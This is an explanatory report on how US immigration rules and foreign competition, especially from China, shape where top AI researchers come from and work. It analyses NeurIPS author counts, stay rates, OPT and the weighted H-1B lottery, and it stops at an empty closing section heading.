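# Skilled immigration and the long-run supply of top AI researchers to the United States

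## Who the top AI researchers are and how they reach the United States

AI research in the United States depends heavily on people who first studied elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, sampled researchers whose papers were accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading annual machine-learning conference. Its September 2026 report, *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, found that 34 percent worked in the United States, but only 13 percent had taken their first degree there. Even if everyone with an American first degree had stayed, about three in five of those working in the country would have taken theirs abroad.

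Since 2025 the American government has tightened the rules for foreign students and skilled workers. Over the same period other countries, especially China, have become better places to do AI research. If both trends continue, will the best AI researchers still gather in the United States?

### Why economists look at so small a group

Estimates of how many people work in AI in the United States vary widely. *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a research organisation, lists figures from about 40,000, the number of people in the official occupation of computer and information research scientist, to about 285,000, a property firm's estimate of AI jobs. Many of these people apply methods that others invented. The inventors are far fewer, and there are good reasons to study them separately.

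Gaining or losing a few top researchers may matter more to a country than their number suggests, partly because an idea, unlike a machine, does not get used up. The Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, came from a single paper with eight authors, and AI companies around the world now build on it. Kraus (2025), in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, counts six foreign-born researchers among the eight.

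Published methods cross borders quickly, but it still matters to governments where the people who invent them live, because much of what a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable models) needs to know is never published, such as which mix of data works, which training runs failed, and which small tricks rescued the others. Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese report on the market for researchers, compares this know-how to a recipe that travels with the cook. One full training experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan, so choosing the wrong method can waste far more than several researchers earn in a year. A recruiter told the outlet that about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of building a language model. The figure is a guess, and recruiters profit from scarcity, but it does explain why companies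 bid as they do. Kraus reports that pay packages for the most sought-after researchers in the United States have reached nine figures.

Researchers also make their colleagues more productive. O'Brien (2026), in *Closing America's Front Door*, cites an estimate that skilled immigrants account for about a third of American innovation between 1990 and 2016, more than half of it through their effect on American-born colleagues. The estimate covers all fields, so it is only suggestive for AI. If it holds for AI too, it is another reason why it matters where researchers work, since the benefit goes mostly to the people they work with.

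The available data don't match this argument well. In the longest-running count, any author of an accepted NeurIPS paper is a top-tier researcher. The 2025 conference had 25,677 authors, far more than the few hundred people frontier labs compete to hire. A country could keep its share of NeurIPS authors while losing the people who know how to run a very large training job, or the reverse.

Figures for technology workers in general are an even worse guide. About 730,000 people held an H-1B, the main American work visa for graduates, in 2025, according to an estimate in Brookings' *How the Trump administration is eroding the immigrant talent pipeline* (2026). A rule that greatly affects most of them may matter little to a company about to pay a researcher millions. But very few people can command that pay at 22. Future top researchers usually first deal with immigration officials as students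 with good grades and perhaps one paper, when they look much like other applicants. *Most of America's Top AI Companies Were Founded by Immigrants* (2025) cites a 2020 study which found that more than 70 percent of the immigrant founders of leading American AI start-ups had first come on student visas. The piece comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that favours more skilled immigration and where O'Brien also works.

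### The path from a foreign university to permanent residence

An American scientist's path from a first degree to a research job is demanding but legally simple. O'Brien points out that a foreign classmate needs the government's approval at every stage.

The usual path begins with a first degree at home and an application to an American doctoral programme. Admitted students can then apply for an F-1 student visa, which has no annual cap, though some hold a J-1 exchange visa instead. The doctorate normally takes more than four years. Students work under an advisor, publish, and often intern at a company, with work authorisation tied to their student visa.

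After graduation, a new PhD graduate can stay on student status and work through Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lasts one year for graduates in any field and up to three years for those in science and technology. The employer uses that time to seek an H-1B visa for the graduate. Most employers must enter a lottery for 85,000 new places a year, so three years of OPT can allow several tries. Universities and non-profit research bodies can sponsor people outside the limit.

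The last step is permanent residence, the green card. Brookings reports that about three-quarters of employment-based green cards go to people already in the country on a temporary visa. Limits on each country's share of the total make the wait very long for some. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites an older estimate of around 50 years for an Indian with an AI doctorate, who can work in the United States during the wait.

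Fry and Glennon (2025), in *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent*, followed 1,757 people who finished AI doctorates at leading American universities between 2014 and 2018. They describe three obstacles to an American company hiring a 22-year-old directly from abroad: companies struggle to judge foreign degrees, work visas are scarce, and people hear about jobs through local networks that outsiders lack. An American doctorate gets around all three. Student visas are not capped, advisors know people in industry, and internships let companies see students' work before committing to hire them.

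Everyone in Fry and Glennon's sample had an American doctorate, so their study can show how this route works but not how many researchers bypass it. Many H-1B workers do bypass it. According to Brookings, former student-visa holders account for roughly 40 percent of first-time approvals. O'Brien writes that recent graduates on OPT make up the bulk of applications, which is hard to reconcile with that figure unless the two sources count different things. An American doctorate seems to matter more among the very top researchers. Fry and Glennon note that all 11 prominent AI scientists Meta hired when it opened its Superintelligence Lab in 2025 were immigrants, and that nearly all had American doctorates.

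Researchers who never studied in the United States can come by two other routes. A company can hire them directly from abroad, on an H-1B or on an O-1A, an uncapped visa for people of extraordinary ability. Or it can employ them in a foreign office for at least a year and then transfer them to an American one on an L-1. Brookings describes the O-1 and L-1 as less common than the H-1B. The O-1 suits people with an established reputation and the L-1 suits people who already work for a company with an American office, so neither does much for promising students.

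Fry and Glennon use Ji Lin's career to illustrate the main route. Lin earned an undergraduate degree in China and then a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under Song Han, who is also Chinese-born. Lin worked closely with industry as a student, then joined Nvidia and OpenAI and contributed to GPT-4. Fry and Glennon regard this sequence as typical of the Chinese and Indian graduates in their data.

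### Origin, stock, inflow and the two rates

A statistician would record Ji Lin as a researcher of Chinese origin who works in the United States, where origin means the country of the first university degree. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls this "a rough proxy" for the country a person comes from. It mainly misses immigrants, since someone who grew up in Beijing and took a first degree at Berkeley counts as American. Fry and Glennon tested the proxy by asking the graduates in their study where they were from, and found that it had correctly labelled 98 percent of the Americans who replied but only 81 percent of the immigrants. The exact percentages are shaky because only about one in seven of the people they emailed completed the survey, but it makes sense that counts by first degree understate how many researchers are immigrants.

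The other terms are easier to follow with some invented numbers. Suppose the world has 1,000 top researchers, and 400 of them work in the United States. Those 400 are the American *stock*. The *inflow* is the number who arrive from abroad in a year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrivals from abroad (inflow) | – | 50 | 35 |
| New researchers educated in America | – | 10 | 10 |
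| Departures and retirements | – | 20 | 20 |
| Researchers working in America (stock) | 400 | 440 | 465 |
| Researchers worldwide | 1,000 | 1,250 | 1,500 |
| American share of the world total | 40% | 35% | 31% |

In the third year the inflow drops by 30 percent, but the stock still grows because arrivals and new graduates together outnumber the people who leave. The American share falls throughout because the rest of the world is adding researchers faster. In Carnegie's actual counts, the American share fell from 46 percent in 2022 to 34 percent in 2025, while China's rose from 27 to 41 percent. These shares don't show whether the number of researchers in America rose or fell.

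A *retention rate* is the share of researchers from a country who work there. If 500 of the 1,000 researchers in year 1 took their first degree in one foreign country and 300 of them work there, that country's retention rate is 60 percent. A *stay rate* is the share of foreigners with American doctorates who are still in the United States a given number of years after graduating. If 40 of them graduated five years ago and 32 are still in the country, the five-year stay rate is 80 percent. Actual stay rates are also high. O'Brien cites official figures showing that three-quarters of the international students who earned science and engineering doctorates in 2017–2019 still lived in the United States in 2023.

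A country's retention rate and the American stay rate are easy to confuse, but they can move independently. If more students skip the American doctorate and build careers at home, their country's retention rate rises. The American stay rate need not change, because it covers only people who trained in the United States. The United States could therefore keep nearly everyone it trains and still gain fewer researchers, because fewer people come to train.

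### What could change the flow

The rules on who may enter the United States, and on what terms, were unusually unsettled in late 2026. Caltech's *Tracking Immigration Changes*, a running list of new rules, shows that a court had suspended a $100,000 fee on H-1B petitions for workers still abroad, and that a plan to charge universities $70,000 or more for each graduate's OPT was only a proposal. Brookings' *What does the new duration of status rule mean for international students* describes a July 2026 regulation that ended the practice of letting students remain for as long as their degree took. Someone who starts a doctorate in 2027 will need OPT in about 2032 and has to guess what the rules will be by then, so even a proposal that never takes effect can deter them.

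Whether researchers want to come to the United States depends partly on their opportunities at home. Chinese universities admitted about 1 million students a year in 1998 and more than 9 million by 2020, and Fry and Glennon argue that good research jobs did not keep pace, in China or in India. The result was a surplus of able graduates with a strong reason to leave. *Convergence*, the narrowing of the gap between the United States and other countries in pay, computing power and research quality, weakens that reason, but it is incomplete. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports top yearly pay in China of 20 million yuan ($2.78 million), which is well below the largest American offers. A recruiter in the same report thinks only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford heavy pre-training.

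However, American pay and access to computing power for training and running models attract researchers to the United States. Researchers who want to study how very large models behave have to work where someone can afford to train them, and Fry and Glennon note that American companies operate nearly two-thirds of the world's AI computing hubs.

The inflow is the product of these forces, so their joint effect is hard to guess. In another invented case, there are 1,000 strong graduates abroad, 40 percent of them want to come to America, and 75 percent of those get in, which makes 300 arrivals. If the number of graduates doubles, but the share who want to come falls to 25 percent and the share who get in falls to 60 percent, there are still 300 arrivals. Without the growth in graduates, the same two declines would have cut the inflow to 150. Even if the number of arrivals stays at 300, the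 group might be weaker if the graduates with the best offers at home are the ones who stay there.

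## Counts of where top AI researchers come from and work

The best-known figures on top AI researchers come from a series of studies that MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute, launched in 2020. The Carnegie Endowment took over the series after MacroPolo closed in 2025. Each edition gives the shares of NeurIPS authors by country of first degree and by country of work.

### Three editions of one count

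MacroPolo (2019) first estimated how many authors at the 2018 NeurIPS conference came from China by looking up 69 of the 1,087 with Chinese surnames, which left a margin of error of nearly eight percentage points either way. For the 2019 conference it traced 675 authors of any background, and it drew another random sample for 2022. Carnegie's 2025 edition covers 10,280 of the conference's 25,677 authors, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that Carnegie used the career histories researchers enter on their own profiles on OpenReview, the website NeurIPS uses for submissions, and that AI coding tools helped process the histories and people checked the results.

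| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% | 13% |
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% | 57% |
| Chinese-origin researchers who work in China | 34% | 57% | 69% |

The shares with a decimal come from The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. The 2022 shares of first degrees come from MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) for China and The New York Times' *In One Key A.I. Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S* for the United States. The 34 percent figure for Chinese-origin researchers who worked in China in 2019 comes from MacroPolo's *America’s Got AI Talent* (2020).

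China's share of first degrees roughly doubled in six years, and so did the share of its graduates who work in China. Together, these changes explain the roughly fourfold rise in the share of researchers working there. Foreigners contributed almost nothing to the rise. In 2025, 57 percent of researchers had taken their first degree in China, and 69 percent of those graduates worked there. They made up about 39 percent of all researchers, and therefore nearly all of the 41 percent who worked in China.

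A random sample of 675 people has a margin of error of about four points for the American share, so chance can't explain a fall from 59 to 34 percent. A random sample of 10,280 people would have a margin of about one point, but Carnegie instead used authors with complete career histories. If people at American companies fill in their profiles less carefully than students in China do, the count understates the American share, however many authors it includes.

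*The Economist* made its own count of researchers at the same 2025 conference. According to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, it found that half had started out in China and 37 percent worked there. Carnegie's figures are 57 and 41 percent. Both counts show the same trend, but they differ by several points, which is a good reason not to rely on the exact percentages.

There are also two versions of the 2022 figures. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang 2025) repeats MacroPolo's original result, which put the American share at 42 percent and the Chinese share at 28 percent. Nine months later, Carnegie's new edition gave 46.4 and 27.1 percent for the same conference.

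The most likely reason for the change is a different rule for deciding where someone works, though this is a guess. MacroPolo's first edition used the employer's headquarters for one chart and the researcher's own location for another. The choice matters for people like Kaiming He, who co-wrote one of this century's most cited papers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, as 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026) recounts. He would have counted as working in the United States by headquarters but in China by location. A switch to headquarters would raise the American figure and lower the Chinese one, as the revision did. Carnegie's new edition also implies that 46 percent of the 2022 authors earned their first degree in China, compared with 47 percent in MacroPolo's. A different rule about employers can't explain that difference, though rounding might.

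The American share fell by 12 percentage points in three years if measured from the revised figure, or by 8 if measured from the original. The revised figure is probably the better starting point, because Carnegie presumably calculated the figures for both years the same way.

### The 30-to-1 ratio and the net gain

Some news outlets have misread the 30-to-1 ratio between the United States and China in Carnegie's report. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) describes one researcher who "made the reverse move from the United States to China" for every 30 Chinese researchers working in America. The summary of The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) uses a similar phrase, "the opposite journey". Carnegie invited the mistake by calling the ratio a balance of talent flows.

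The ratio compares how many Chinese-origin researchers work in the United States at one moment with how many American-origin researchers work in China. Some of them may have moved twenty years ago. The ratio also leaves out people who have returned to their home country. Yang Zhilin, who founded the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took a first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, then went home. He would count as a Chinese-origin researcher working in China, so he is in neither group. If a thousand people like Yang went back next year, the ratio would reflect this only as a fall in the number of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States.

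The ratio was 46 to 1 in 2022, but the drop to 30 may mean very little. KrASIA reports that 38 percent of the top researchers at American organisations that year had graduated from Chinese universities. If the 2022 sample was as small as the one for 2019, that would be about 120 people, and a ratio of 46 to 1 would mean there were only two or three Americans in China. One more would have lowered the ratio substantially.

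The American "net gain" of 2,145 researchers in 2025 is the number of sampled researchers who work in the United States minus the number who took their first degree there. It does not measure migration during that year. The published percentages confirm this. Of the 10,280 researchers sampled, 34.2 percent (about 3,516) work in the United States and 13 percent (about 1,336) took their first degree there. The difference is 2,180, which matches 2,145 after allowing for rounding in the 13 percent. China's "net loss" of 1,729 is calculated the same way.

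In the same data, about 65 percent of the top AI researchers working in the United States took their first degree abroad. The country has 3,516 of these researchers, a net gain of 2,145 over the 1,371 who took their first degree in the United States. Carnegie puts the American retention rate at 89 percent, so about 1,220 of the 1,371 work in the country, leaving about 2,296 who first studied elsewhere.

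The foreign-origin share of top AI researchers at American institutions has changed little. Sheehan and Zhuang put it at 69 percent in 2019. For 2022, MacroPolo reports that researchers of American and Chinese origin together made up 75 percent of the pool. KrASIA puts the Chinese-origin share at 38 percent, which leaves 37 percent of American origin and 63 percent from abroad. The mix of countries did change, with researchers from countries other than the United States and China falling from 42 percent of the pool in 2019 to 25 percent in 2022. Carnegie finds that the Chinese-origin share has since risen by another four points. The United States now depends on China for most of its foreign researchers, and it screens Chinese students more strictly than those from any other country.

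### Shares and headcounts

Whether the American headcount fell along with the American share depends on how fast the total number of authors grew. For the headcount to have fallen between 2022 and 2025, the total must have grown by less than a factor of 46.4 ÷ 34.2 = 1.36, or 36 percent. (With the original 42 percent, the threshold is 23 percent.)

The total almost certainly grew by more than that. NeurIPS (2022) reported accepting 2,905 papers that year. MacroPolo's lower figure of 2,671 seems to leave out papers on datasets and some that had already appeared in journals. The 2025 conference accepted 5,823 papers, twice the number NeurIPS reported for 2022.

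Papers could double while the number of authors barely grows, but that would take an odd change in how people work. The American headcount could have fallen only if there were more than 18,900 authors in 2022, or 6.5 different people per paper, compared with 25,677 authors, or 4.4 per paper, in 2025. Teams have instead been getting larger. According to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026), the average number of authors on a NeurIPS paper roughly tripled between 1987 and 2024.

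If the number of authors simply doubled along with the number of papers, and if the sampled authors resemble the rest, the headcounts look roughly like this:

| | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All authors | 12,800 | 25,700 | +100% |
| Working in the United States | 5,900 | 8,800 | +48% |
| Working in China | 3,500 | 10,400 | +200% |
| Chinese-origin, working outside China | 2,500 | 4,500 | +79% |

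On these estimates, many more Chinese graduates worked abroad in 2025 than in 2022 (last row), even though China's retention rate rose from 57 to 69 percent. The rate rose because the number who had papers accepted while working in China grew even faster.

### Whether a NeurIPS author is still an elite researcher

The United States may have kept its share of the very best researchers while the conference accepted more people below that level. The conference's growth gives this some support. *The Global AI Talent Tracker* (2020) records that 15,920 researchers submitted papers in 2019. More researchers than that had papers accepted in 2025.

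MacroPolo described the researchers it counted as roughly the top 20 percent of AI researchers because NeurIPS accepted 21.6 percent of papers in 2019 and 25.6 percent in 2022. But the acceptance rate for papers doesn't show where their authors rank among AI researchers. A professor with ten submissions has a good chance of getting at least one accepted, and people who submit to NeurIPS are above average as a group. A steady acceptance rate means that a paper still has to beat about the same proportion of submissions, but the quality of those submissions may have changed.

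Many authors are also still students. MacroPolo calculated in 2020 that sending home every foreign student would cut the number of top-tier students in America by more than 60 percent and the whole American pool by nearly 20 percent. Students must therefore have made up about three in ten of the pool. The count weights them all equally, though some will go on to run laboratories and others will never publish again.

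Luck also affects which papers are accepted. After experiments with its own reviewers, NeurIPS called judging the quality of papers "an extremely noisy process". The noise matters much less for a country's share of 25,000 authors than for a student with one submission, since good and bad luck mostly cancel out unless reviewers favour one country's papers.

Reviewers are under growing pressure, though. ICLR, a similar conference, reviewed 4,833 papers for its 2023 meeting and 40,458 for 2027, according to *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026). The total more than doubled in the final year, and each paper got less reviewing. That jump came after NeurIPS 2025, so it mainly affects the next edition of the talent count.

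Counting a fixed number of top papers each year avoids this problem. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics from a Stanford University institute, includes the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year. Researchers in the United States contributed to 64 of them in 2021 and 46 in 2024, while researchers in China contributed to 33 and 41. (A paper with authors in both countries counts for both.) The United States' lead shrank from 31 papers to 5. The conference's growth may exaggerate how far the United States has slipped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the top 100 is always the same size.

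### How many researchers leave

The American share could have fallen because researchers left the United States or because newer researchers were working elsewhere. To test the first possibility, Sheehan and Zhuang returned to the 2019 sample, in which 100 of the 675 researchers were of Chinese origin and worked at American institutions. By late 2025, 87 of those 100 still worked at American institutions, ten worked for Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Of the 87 researchers still at American institutions, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in temporary research posts.

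Losing 13 of 100 researchers over six years is an exit rate of about 2.3 percent a year (0.977^6 ≈ 0.87). With a sample of only 100, the 95 percent confidence interval for the number still in the United States is about 79 to 92, which corresponds to an annual exit rate of 1.3 to 3.9 percent.

Even the top of that range, 2.3 percent a year, is too low to explain the fall in the American share. If researchers working in the United States in 2022 had left at that rate and nobody had replaced them, while the number of authors worldwide stayed the same, the American share would have dropped from 46.4 percent to about 43 percent by 2025. It actually dropped to 34.2 percent. Most of the fall must come from researchers who entered the field elsewhere.

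The follow-up includes only people who had already reached an American institution by 2019, so it has no data on students who were deciding in 2025 whether to come. Most of the six years also came before the latest restrictions. A head count gives every departure the same weight, but ten departures like those to China might matter more than fifty ordinary ones. Of the ten people who went there, two founded start-ups, two took senior posts at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders was Yang, whose company has raised more than a billion dollars and makes some of the world's best open models.

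### Measures of migration

Attempts to measure movement directly give much more alarming figures. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that the number of AI scholars "moving to the United States" has fallen 89 percent since 2017 and 80 percent in the last year.

The wording of the Stanford figure suggests a drop in arrivals, but it probably measures net inflow, meaning arrivals minus departures. Fudan University's summary of the same findings describes an 89 percent fall in *net* inflow, and Fortune (2026) adds that more researchers still enter the country than leave it. Net inflow can fall much more sharply than arrivals. If 1,000 researchers arrive in one year and 500 leave, the net inflow is 500. If 800 arrive and 745 leave some years later, the net inflow is 55, a fall of 89 percent, although arrivals are down by only a fifth. If the Stanford figure is a net one, we can't use it to work out how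 many people have stopped coming.

If the net flow fell 89 percent from its 2017 level and 80 percent in the last year, then the last year accounts for about half of the whole decline, not 80 percent of it as The Next Web (2026) reported. With the 2017 level set at 100, the flow fell from 55 to 11 in the last year, which is 44 of the 89 points lost. That is still a very steep drop, but a net flow close to zero can change by a large percentage when only a few people change their plans.

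Zeki, a company that sells data on technical talent, also found in 2025 that about as many top AI people were leaving the United States as were arriving, according to Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* (2025). Zeki follows about 800,000 people in 115 countries through public records. Net arrivals began to fall in late 2022, so the restrictions of 2025 can't have started the decline. Zeki blames cuts to federal science funding, weaker hiring by large companies, and other countries' efforts to build their own AI industries.

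This is consistent with Carnegie's net gain of 2,145, because that gain is the result of decades of immigration. A country can have thousands more researchers than it educated even if it adds none this year.

The bigger weakness is that Zeki leaves out China, where more of the foreign researchers in America earned their first degree than anywhere else. Its data may miss Chinese graduates who come to the United States, researchers who return to China, or both. The Stanford report is also affected, because it uses Zeki's head counts when it says the United States has more AI researchers and developers than any other country "by far". ThePrint lists those counts as 220,520 for the United States, 50,460 for India and 48,520 for Germany. They can't show whether the United States has more researchers than China.

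### Head counts and the staff of frontier labs

Digital Science, a company that analyses research publications, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. City AM reports that China's total is larger than those of the United States, Britain and Europe combined.

Zeki's American figure is nearly 16 times Digital Science's. Zeki counts anyone who has written an AI paper or registered an invention, whereas Digital Science's "active" researchers presumably publish regularly. Neither figure is much use alone, but the ratio of Chinese to American researchers can be compared at different levels of selection. The ratio is 3.6 in Digital Science's count, 1.2 among NeurIPS authors, and 0.9 among the 100 most-cited papers. China's lead seems to shrink as the standard rises, though this pattern is rough because the sources differ in method and date.

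All three measures depend on publications, and frontier labs leave much of their work unpublished. In the Stanford report, 19 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2022 came from industry alone, but only six did in 2024, although industry's share of notable new models kept growing. (The report has a separate count for papers that companies wrote with universities.) Google was the top institution in the NeurIPS count for 2022, and Peking University took its place in 2025. This may partly reflect Google publishing less. A researcher who stops publishing drops out of the count without leaving the country, and since the most advanced labs are American, the counts probably understate the United States' position.

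Unlike counts based on publications, lists of staff at frontier labs include people who no longer publish. According to 凤凰网, a leaked list showed that half of the initial team at Meta's Superintelligence Lab came from China. 凤凰网 also cites *The Economist*, which found that 15 percent of the people OpenAI credited for GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university.

These numbers are further apart than they look, since the 15 percent includes people who took only a master's degree in China. They are also hard to compare. In the first list, "from China" may refer to birth, so someone born in Shanghai with only American degrees could count there but not in the second. Meta was recruiting a small group of star researchers, while the credits for a large commercial model may include many engineers whose work has little to do with research. Between the two figures is the share of NeurIPS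 authors in the United States who took their first degree in China, around 40 percent. For the few hundred people that frontier labs most want to hire, the true share from China could be anywhere between the two lists' figures, and neither list shows whether it is rising or falling.

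## The visas that AI researchers use and how each one selects

OPT depends on an American degree. The H-1B depends either on pay and luck or on the employer. The O-1A and the best green-card categories depend on achievements the applicant can document. A new graduate and an established scientist can therefore face very different odds, even if they work in the same laboratory.

### Optional Practical Training

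Graduates apply for OPT themselves, with no cap, lottery or ranking by pay. The job has to relate to the degree, a requirement that someone with an AI doctorate can easily meet. The main selection happens years earlier, when the university admits the student.

OPT is temporary, so a new AI PhD graduate who hasn't won an H-1B place within three years needs another status or has to leave. But employers have a new reason to hire graduates on OPT. Adams and Reese's *Analyzing the FY 2027 Lottery Data* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the $100,000 H-1B fee doesn't apply to people who change status inside the country.

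### The H-1B draw

An employer applies for the H-1B on the worker's behalf. The job must require highly specialised knowledge and at least a bachelor's degree in the specific field. AI research jobs meet that standard easily, so the obstacle is the cap of 65,000 new places a year, plus 20,000 for people with an American master's degree or doctorate.

Employers register candidates in March for $215 each. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that decides most immigration petitions, selects from them by the end of the month. In 2026, according to the National Law Review, employers then had 90 days from 1 April to file full petitions, and workers could start on 1 October at the earliest. The visa normally allows six years of work.

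Everyone in the draw had the same chance until the Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025) changed the rules, starting with the March 2026 draw. A candidate now gets one to four entries, depending on the wage level of the job. The four levels are official pay bands for each occupation in each local area, and a candidate belongs to the highest band that the offered salary reaches. A candidate can be selected only once, however many entries or employers they have.

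To see how much extra entries help, suppose USCIS shuffles all the entries and works down the pile until it has enough different people, by which point it has gone through a share *t* of the pile. Each entry has a 1 − *t* chance of not being reached. Someone with *w* entries loses only if USCIS reaches none of them, which has a probability of about (1 − *t*)^*w*, so their chance of selection is about 1 − (1 − *t*)^*w*.

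People with American advanced degrees get a second chance. USCIS first fills 65,000 places from all entrants, then picks another 20,000 people from those with American advanced degrees, according to Cozen O'Connor's *FY2027 H-1B Lottery Registration Period Announced*. The same weights apply in both draws, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Weighted Odds FY2027's High Stakes H-1B Lottery*. If the second draw selects a share *s* of the remaining entries, a candidate misses out only by losing both draws, so the chance of selection becomes 1 − [(1 − *t*)(1 − *s*)]^*w*. The table uses *t* = 0.2 and an invented value of 0.1 for *s*.

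| Wage level | Entries | Chance without an American advanced degree | Chance with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 20% | 28% |
| II | 2 | 36% | 48% |
| III | 3 | 49% | 63% |
| IV | 4 | 59% | 73% |

Someone with four entries has slightly less than three times the chance of someone with one, because winning with a second entry adds nothing. Repeated attempts help in the same way as extra entries. If the odds stay the same, a level I graduate with an American doctorate who enters three years in a row has a 63 percent chance of winning at least once, the same as a level III graduate has in a single year. More than a third of these level I graduates would still have no visa when their OPT ends.

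The government's forecasts seem to leave out the effect of wasted entries. Manifest Law's *Analyzing Our H-1B Selection Results FY2027* lists the department's projected chances for levels I to IV as 15.3, 30.6, 45.9 and 61.2 percent, which rise in exact proportion to the number of entries. If level I candidates had a 15.3 percent chance, the formula would give level IV candidates only 49 percent. The projections therefore exaggerate how much the rule favours level IV over level I.

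Among Manifest's own clients, the rates for levels I through IV were 24.5, 50.0, 69.2 and 65.2 percent. The rule can't make level IV candidates less successful than level III ones, so the lower rate at level IV probably comes from small numbers or a different mix of degrees. Given the level I rate, the formula predicts 68 percent at level IV, which is close to the actual rate.

### The first weighted draw

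USCIS published its first results in May 2026. The agency's figures appear in *USCIS Reaches FY2027 H-1B Visa Cap*, from SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, and in NDTV's *Days Of Abusing H-1B Visas Are Over*. Registrations fell by 38.5 percent, from 343,981 to 211,600. Of the people selected, 71.5 percent had an American advanced degree, up from 57 percent a year earlier, and 17.7 percent were at the lowest wage level. USCIS presented these results as evidence that its policies were ending the use of the programme for cheap labour.

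The change in degrees is weak evidence of the weighting's effect, because the $100,000 fee affected the same lottery. Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Workers’ H-1B Lottery Wins Boosted Under New Trump Framework* (2026) thought the fee was the main reason for the smaller pool. In earlier years, about four in ten new H-1B workers came from abroad, and many of them presumably had no American degree.

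Suppose 20 of every 100 candidates had dropped out, all of them without an American advanced degree. The share with such a degree would have risen from 57 percent to 71 percent (57 of 80), even if everyone left had an equal chance of selection. The pool shrank by almost twice that much.

The level I figure is more informative because the weights affect it directly. But it also depends on how many level I candidates registered, and some employers may have raised salaries to reach the next band. Demand was also falling before the draw. The Department of Labor's *LCA Selected Statistics FY2026 Q1* counts 76,164 applications, including renewals, from employers to certify the pay and conditions of H-1B and similar jobs in October to December 2025, down 23.1 percent. Bloomberg Law also heard that technology companies were hiring fewer people and preferred senior ones.

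For candidates already in the United States, the smaller pool largely made up for the new weights. One law firm told Bloomberg Law that its largest clients had selection rates of 44 to 71 percent, up from about one in three in earlier years. The rate was above three in four for people with master's degrees at the top wage level. The selection rate for Manifest's level I clients was only slightly below the 29 percent it gives as the previous average, and rates above level I were much higher. If the fee disappears and employers return to hiring from abroad, the odds will worsen at every level.

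### Pay as a measure of talent

The government made the change partly because demand for H-1B visas had exceeded supply for more than a decade, and a random draw gave a routine programmer the same chance as an exceptional scientist. The Department of Homeland Security argues that Congress created the visa for highly skilled workers, that pay generally reflects skill, and that companies had been using the lottery to bring in cheap labour. It cites EIG's argument that wages reflect what a company expects a worker to contribute.

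The department issued a stricter rule in 2021 that would have ranked candidates by wage level and filled the places from the top, leaving almost none for level I. A court struck it down because the government had issued it improperly. The new rule gives level I candidates a smaller chance rather than almost none, and the department accepts that some entry-level workers "may still be highly skilled".

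Critics replied that a wage level is a poor measure of skill because it compares people only within one occupation and area. Suppose that in one city, level I for computer research scientists runs from $130,000 to just under $165,000, while level IV for accountants starts at $105,000. A new PhD graduate in AI earning $160,000 would be at level I and get one entry, while an accountant with twenty years' experience earning $110,000 would be at level IV and get four. With the odds used above, the accountant would have a 59 percent chance of selection, and the AI graduate would have a 28 percent chance even with the extra draw for American degrees.

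The department answers that comparing people within an occupation stops high-paying industries and cities from taking most of the places. It also calls the wage survey the best available data, though it concedes that the survey doesn't record skill or experience. The first point is a fair argument against ranking everyone by salary, which would favour bankers in New York over engineers in Ohio, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the AI doctor. If a salary shows what someone is worth to an employer, as the department argues, the rule discards much of that information when it compares people in different occupations.

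However, the problem is smaller for the researchers that frontier labs most want. The level depends on the salary offered, so a company can put a 27-year-old at level IV by paying a veteran's salary, which is a small expense for a lab competing for top researchers. New PhDs at ordinary companies have less bargaining power, and researchers at start-ups may have the worst odds. Start-ups often pay partly in shares, and the department doesn't count stock options as wages because their value is uncertain. A researcher with a modest salary and a stake worth millions could therefore be at level I.

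A Labor Department proposal described in SHRM's *USCIS Completes H-1B Lottery* could make this worse. It would raise the minimum wages that employers must pay foreign workers, making early-career staff more expensive to sponsor. If the wage bands used in the lottery also rise by the same amount, someone whose salary stays the same could drop a level and lose entries.

The rule may still be open to legal challenge. The immigration statute requires the government to issue these visas "in the order in which petitions are filed", and in 2019 the department wrote that giving priority by salary would need a change in the law. It now argues that "filed" is ambiguous when too many petitions arrive at once, and that the statute lets the department decide how to choose among them.

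### Universities and non-profit laboratories

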